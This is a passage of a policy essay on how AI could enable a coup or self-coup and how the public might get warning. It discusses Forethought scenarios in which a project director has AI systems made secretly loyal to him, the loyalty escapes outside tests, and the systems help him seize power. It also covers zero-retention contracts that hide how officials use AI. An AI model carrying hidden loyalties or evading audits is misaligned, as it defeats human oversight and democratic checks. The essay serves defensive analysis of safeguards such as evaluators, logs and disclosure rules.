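Forethought writes that government contracts often require zero data retention, meaning the AI company keeps no record of how officials use its system. An engineer who would object to a particular use may therefore never hear of it. The government could also switch to a more compliant supplier, and outsiders might see only that it chose a new supplier at a reasonable price.

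Forethought worries that AI will leave nobody inside the agency to refuse or "slow-roll" an unlawful order. It cites South Korea in 2024 as a case where commanders refused, but the courts' findings fit slow-rolling by ordinary soldiers better. That kind of resistance is hard to build into an AI system, which would have to be trained to have a reason to delay.

Of the three AI settings, this one would probably give the longest warning. Large purchases, new rules and the departure of permanent officials take months and leave public records. In Forethought's own scenario for a government, a popular president publicly announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts allow it.

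People would therefore see the change but disagree about what it meant. The government could defend automation as cheaper and faster, which it often is. Opposition politicians would criticize it whether or not they feared a self-coup, and the president's supporters could dismiss their warnings as partisan, as in South Korea. A warning would be more credible if it came from officials the president had appointed, or if the new systems went first to bodies that check his power, such as an electoral commission.

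### A classified project

In another of Forethought's scenarios, set in 2030, the US government brings the most advanced AI development into a single project. The project's director gradually replaces human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has these systems make later ones secretly loyal to him. Outside bodies test these later systems but can't detect the loyalty, because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs. The military deploys the systems, and the director uses them to take power.

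The whole scenario depends on AI much more capable than today's and on one project having a large lead. But the early steps require only a director with broad authority, and classifying the project would help him hide them. A researcher he dismisses from a classified project can't legally tell a reporter what she refused to do. He may also be able to remove her by having her clearance withdrawn, and outsiders wouldn't know that she had lost it or why.

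Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that the director would not need every system on his side. If about 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person, and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% might be enough. An inspector who checked ten systems at random would miss all the loyal ones about 35% of the time, even with a test that never failed.

A large project would be hard to keep entirely secret, because it needs well-known researchers, and their colleagues elsewhere would notice them leaving for government work. Those departures would reveal that the project exists, but not that a purge was happening inside it. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. According to Forethought, people who had worked on it founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 and supported civilian control of atomic energy. They could campaign openly only after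 the bomb's existence had become public.

The public would probably get no advance notice. Legislators or inspectors with security clearances might get months, if staff could reach them and they understood the technology well enough to see the danger. Their warning would be hard to believe, because they could not show the evidence and officials with the same clearances could contradict them. A joint warning from members of rival parties would be more credible, which is a reason to brief several parties from the start.

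### Reporting departures from safety posts

The most direct remedy would be to make companies and agencies report when someone leaves a post responsible for safeguards. The report could go to a regulator or a legislative committee and state how long the post has been empty, who or what now does the work, and whether the person who left disputes the official reason. The committee would not need to publish any names.

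The number of departures alone would be a poor guide to whether a purge was under way. If a company has 40 safety staff and 15% leave each year, about three would normally leave in six months. Forcing out three more would raise the total to six, but if people leave independently, six or more would leave by chance in about 8% of half-year periods. An observer following five such companies would have a 58% chance of seeing at least one false alarm in any given year. The reasons given for the departures and what happened to the vacant posts would therefore matter more than the count.

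Such a rule would also have drawbacks. Some people leave for medical or family reasons and don't want an official asking about them. A company might hesitate to dismiss a safety employee who really had leaked secrets, and someone facing dismissal for poor work could claim to be an objector. Companies could also avoid reporting by giving safety work to people with other job titles. It might be better to report how many people must approve a change to a model's safeguards, because that number would reflect automation and reorganizations as well as dismissals. An intruder could use the same number to work out how many accounts to compromise, so the exact figure should probably go only to the regulator.

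### Reporting changes to model rules

Outsiders can also watch the rules that AI systems follow. Forethought's 2025 report recommends that developers publish model specs, documents that describe how they intend a model to behave. For sensitive uses such as AI research and the military, it recommends that developers show the full text to several trusted parties and publish a redacted version. A dated list of changes would give outsiders a record like Peru's published decrees on military command.

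Publication would not ensure that anyone acted on an important change, and Peru's Congress did not act on one. Developers also revise their specs for ordinary reasons, such as models refusing harmless requests, and a long list of edits could hide a significant one. A spec describes how a developer intends a model to behave, so an outsider would also have to test whether the model follows it. Forethought wants developers to publish the results of such tests too.

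The main objection to full publication is that some details would reveal military secrets or help people misuse the system. Redacting those details would address this, but a government or company could also use redaction to hide the clause that matters most. Forethought therefore proposes giving independent auditors enough access to judge whether each redaction was justified.

### Outside evaluators, logs and whistleblowers

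An evaluator working inside a company could notice an objector's absence without waiting for a leak. Anthropic has begun to allow such evaluators. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that since October six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit evaluators from several organizations, who will verify its safety practices and report incidents.

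Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He says that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. He rejects the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, because those supervisors have legal authority.

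The objection is strong if evaluators are supposed to stop a company from doing something, but weaker if they only need to raise the alarm, because expelling them would itself warn the public. A company could avoid giving that warning by letting their agreement expire or keeping them away from one team. A law guaranteeing access would make both harder, but it would also give the government more influence over companies, which is a drawback if the government is the danger.

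Forethought's later article proposes keeping comprehensive logs of what government officials ask AI systems to do and giving those logs the legal status of federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. AI could make misuse easier to detect in one respect, because AI systems create records automatically and soldiers don't. But the logs would also collect sensitive material in one place, slow some work down, and depend on the honesty of whoever kept them. A president who controlled the agency keeping the logs might order it to stop, so the court or committee would need to notice if they stopped arriving.

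The 2025 report goes further and suggests that AI systems alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. This would partly make up for the loss of people who would have refused to take part but were replaced by automation. However, the systems could mistake fiction, research or military exercises for real plots and make false accusations, and whoever controls the systems could switch the alerts off.

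Forethought also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including freedom for national security staff to talk to Congress. This is much less burdensome than logging everything, but it works only while some people still know what is happening. Its 2025 report therefore recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, and that different human teams control different stages of it. This would slow companies' work. Forethought accepts in the later article that safeguards on government AI can slow its adoption, and that a democracy also has to survive competition from abroad.
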